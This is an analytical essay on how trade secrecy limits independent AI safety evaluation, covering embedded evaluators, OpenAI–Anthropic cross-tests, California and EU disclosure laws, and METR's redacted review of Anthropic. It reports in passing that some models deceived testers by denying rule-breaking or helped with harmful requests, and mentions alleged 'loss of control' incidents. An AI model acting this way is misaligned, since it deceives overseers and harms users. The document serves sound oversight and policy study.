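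Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The limit on publishing keeps an engineer's careless remark about a training method out of a public report, but it could also keep out a remark about a failed safeguard.

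Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support this objection.

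### When OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual filters relaxed. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

Mint, citing The Information, reports that the two companies are negotiating a legally binding agreement for more such tests. Each would send prompts to the other's commercial models through the API that customers' software uses to connect to them, and neither would keep the data.

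Deleting the data would mainly prevent distillation. A thorough safety test can easily produce more than the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers started from. But the testers would still remember what they found. If OpenAI's staff discovered that Claude often gives up on a certain kind of long task, they could tell the team that builds OpenAI's competing product. If the tests covered only the ordinary commercial version, the loss would be small, because any paying customer could find out the same thing. The loss would be greater if the companies relaxed their filters again, because customers never see how the model behaves without them.

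When OpenAI tests Anthropic's models, Anthropic's servers receive the prompts, so Anthropic could also learn what OpenAI considers dangerous and how it measures that. A ban on keeping data should cover those prompts too, because training on them would spoil the test.

The agreement would also need to say who may use the results. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 over internal tests of Claude, which shows how easily the companies can disagree about whether a test is for safety or for product development. Limiting the work to safety staff would help, but tests of commercial models still can't reveal much about unreleased ones, such as those involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

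### What developers have to disclose by law

Since January 2026, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or AI-generated material. The law, Assembly Bill 2013, has no exception for trade secrets.

xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law forces the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The judges cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices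 and climate change. The drug case is apparently *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which drug companies also complained of losing trade secrets and lost. Judges' questions don't always predict their ruling.

The case depends partly on how courts classify the disclosure. They usually uphold laws that require companies to give customers plain facts about a product, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome, but they are much stricter when a law makes someone express an opinion. A list of data sources looks more like a plain fact. It could still hurt xAI if it identifies a supplier that competitors hadn't thought of. A general summary wouldn't reveal the exact data mixture or the filtering, which are more valuable to a competitor, and the public would learn little from it about whether a model is safe.

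California's other disclosure law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), deals directly with safety and does protect trade secrets. Large frontier developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

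SB 53 doesn't require an independent expert to approve each redaction. The attorney general can sue over a violation, but the maximum penalty is $1 million, about what an hour and a half of the lead is worth in the earlier example. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials access to more information about AI models than it gives the public. Developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and publish a summary of their training content. The office can also examine a model, including its source code if necessary, and can appoint outside experts to help. Everyone involved must protect trade secrets. An official can therefore check a claim that the developer could not safely publish,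 provided the office has enough people who understand the material.

### Whistleblowers and the antitrust limit

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability under trade secret law when they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The same protection covers documents filed under seal in court. A company that doesn't mention this protection in its confidentiality agreements can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the act from an employee it never told about it.

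The immunity doesn't cover publishing the secret, and probably doesn't cover giving it to an evaluator who is neither a lawyer nor an official. A dangerous practice may also be legal. In California, SB 53 fills part of that gap by protecting staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers, even if no law has been broken.

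The gap matters because of a dispute at OpenAI. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, assessors will learn less from interviews, whatever their contracts allow.

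Antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other, even for safety reasons. Warning a competitor about a prompt that defeats both companies' filters carries little legal risk, because it affects neither prices nor output. In 2014, American antitrust enforcers said much the same about sharing information on cyberattacks. Exchanging launch dates, prices or chip orders is much riskier. Amodei has urged the industry to slow down, but an agreement to do so would also be much riskier, because it would delay products that the companies would otherwise compete to release.

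A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that banning competitive bids protected the public from unsafe work. Developers would face less legal risk if Congress authorised a joint slowdown or a regulator ordered one. An evaluator who works at two developers could also turn a safety review into the kind of exchange that the law forbids by telling each how far the other has got.

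### Ways to check in confidence

| Design | What an assessor can verify | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | Anything the developer agreed to show; readers can't check the removed evidence | The conclusions, and perhaps a hint from what is missing |
| Secure room | Code, documents and models, on the developer's premises | What an evaluator remembers |
| Rotation limits | Nothing extra, and comparing developers becomes harder | The same facts, but later |
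| Government recipient | Whatever officials can demand and understand | Little, unless an official leaks it or changes jobs |
| Cryptographic proof | Narrow facts that a computer can calculate | Almost nothing beyond the fact itself |

Redacted reports are already in use. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of an earlier risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The public has to trust METR about what those passages contained, so this approach depends on METR's independence.

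A secure room guards against copying, so a developer can let evaluators see more there than it would ever send them. Developers can also limit access to the evidence for a particular claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them. This protects unrelated secrets, but it also keeps evaluators from examining problems that no one thought to make a claim about. The evaluators' questions need protection too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a paper by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne arguing for "mutual privacy", as well as work on secure enclaves, which are protected hardware that can run a private test on a private model.

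Rotation limits are hard to apply because few people can do this work. METR does evaluations for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on working at two developers can realistically apply only to individuals. If an evaluator who spends four months at one developer must then wait four months before joining another, they can start an assignment every eight months instead of every four. The field would then need twice as many evaluators. The limits also make evaluations less useful to the public, because an evaluator who has just seen good monitoring at one company is well placed to notice that another lacks it.

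A waiting period doesn't stop an evaluator from taking a job with a competitor, and California's ban on non-compete clauses would probably void a contract term forbidding it. Bak-Coleman (2026) found related gaps in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly barring control by one. Such control is a realistic concern because Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work while Nvidia, which makes its own models, is buying Hugging Face.

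If a government received the full evidence, the developer would no longer have the final say over access. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go to the government when the company's own board fails to deal with them. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is a useful check on management, but it is still part of OpenAI. A government can also act on what it reads, including in ways the developer dislikes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer facing such a lawsuit would have a new reason to keep its worst evidence from officials, so voluntary reporting probably wouldn't be enough.

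Cryptographic proof would need the least trust. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code calculated from the weights that doesn't reveal them. It then runs an agreed test and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the recorded answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 1,000 runs one after another would take about ten days, and frontier models are much larger. The proof also can't show that the test was good, or that anyone at the company responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

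For now, the most practical arrangement is a secure room and waiting periods for individual reviewers, a public report, and an unredacted copy for a government office whose staff can understand it.

### Do secrecy claims hide safety problems?

The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review that began before the embedded programme. Most METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

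Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is serious, because a leak that narrows a developer's lead can also reduce its time for testing, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests as the company prepares to sell shares.

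The findings Anthropic left in the reports support McCandlish. METR was able to publish the overall speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had been using its redaction rights mainly to avoid embarrassment, it would have wanted to remove those findings.

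Anthropic's own report is harder to defend. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic said the speed-up plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Disclosing the extra doubt would hardly have helped a competitor, which already knew from the public version that the figure was below or near two. Trade secrecy therefore doesn't explain the difference well, though careless summarising might. Outsiders learned of the difference because METR had read both versions.

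OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is also broader than it needs to be to protect OpenAI's methods. It prevents Transluce from publishing a finding that such a model deceives its users, even if the finding reveals nothing about how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI could reasonably answer that an unreleased model's existence and abilities are themselves secret, but that would justify delaying publication rather than banning it permanently.

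An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next invitation may soften a report without being asked, so some of what the public misses may never appear as a redaction. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

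AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, offers a partial remedy. The signatories want evaluators to have protection from retaliation and funding that doesn't depend on flattering results. They would allow redactions only for critical interests such as intellectual property and security, and only for a limited time. For example, a developer could be required to justify each redaction again after six months. By then a competitor would often have caught up, and lifting the redactions would let outsiders check more of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.
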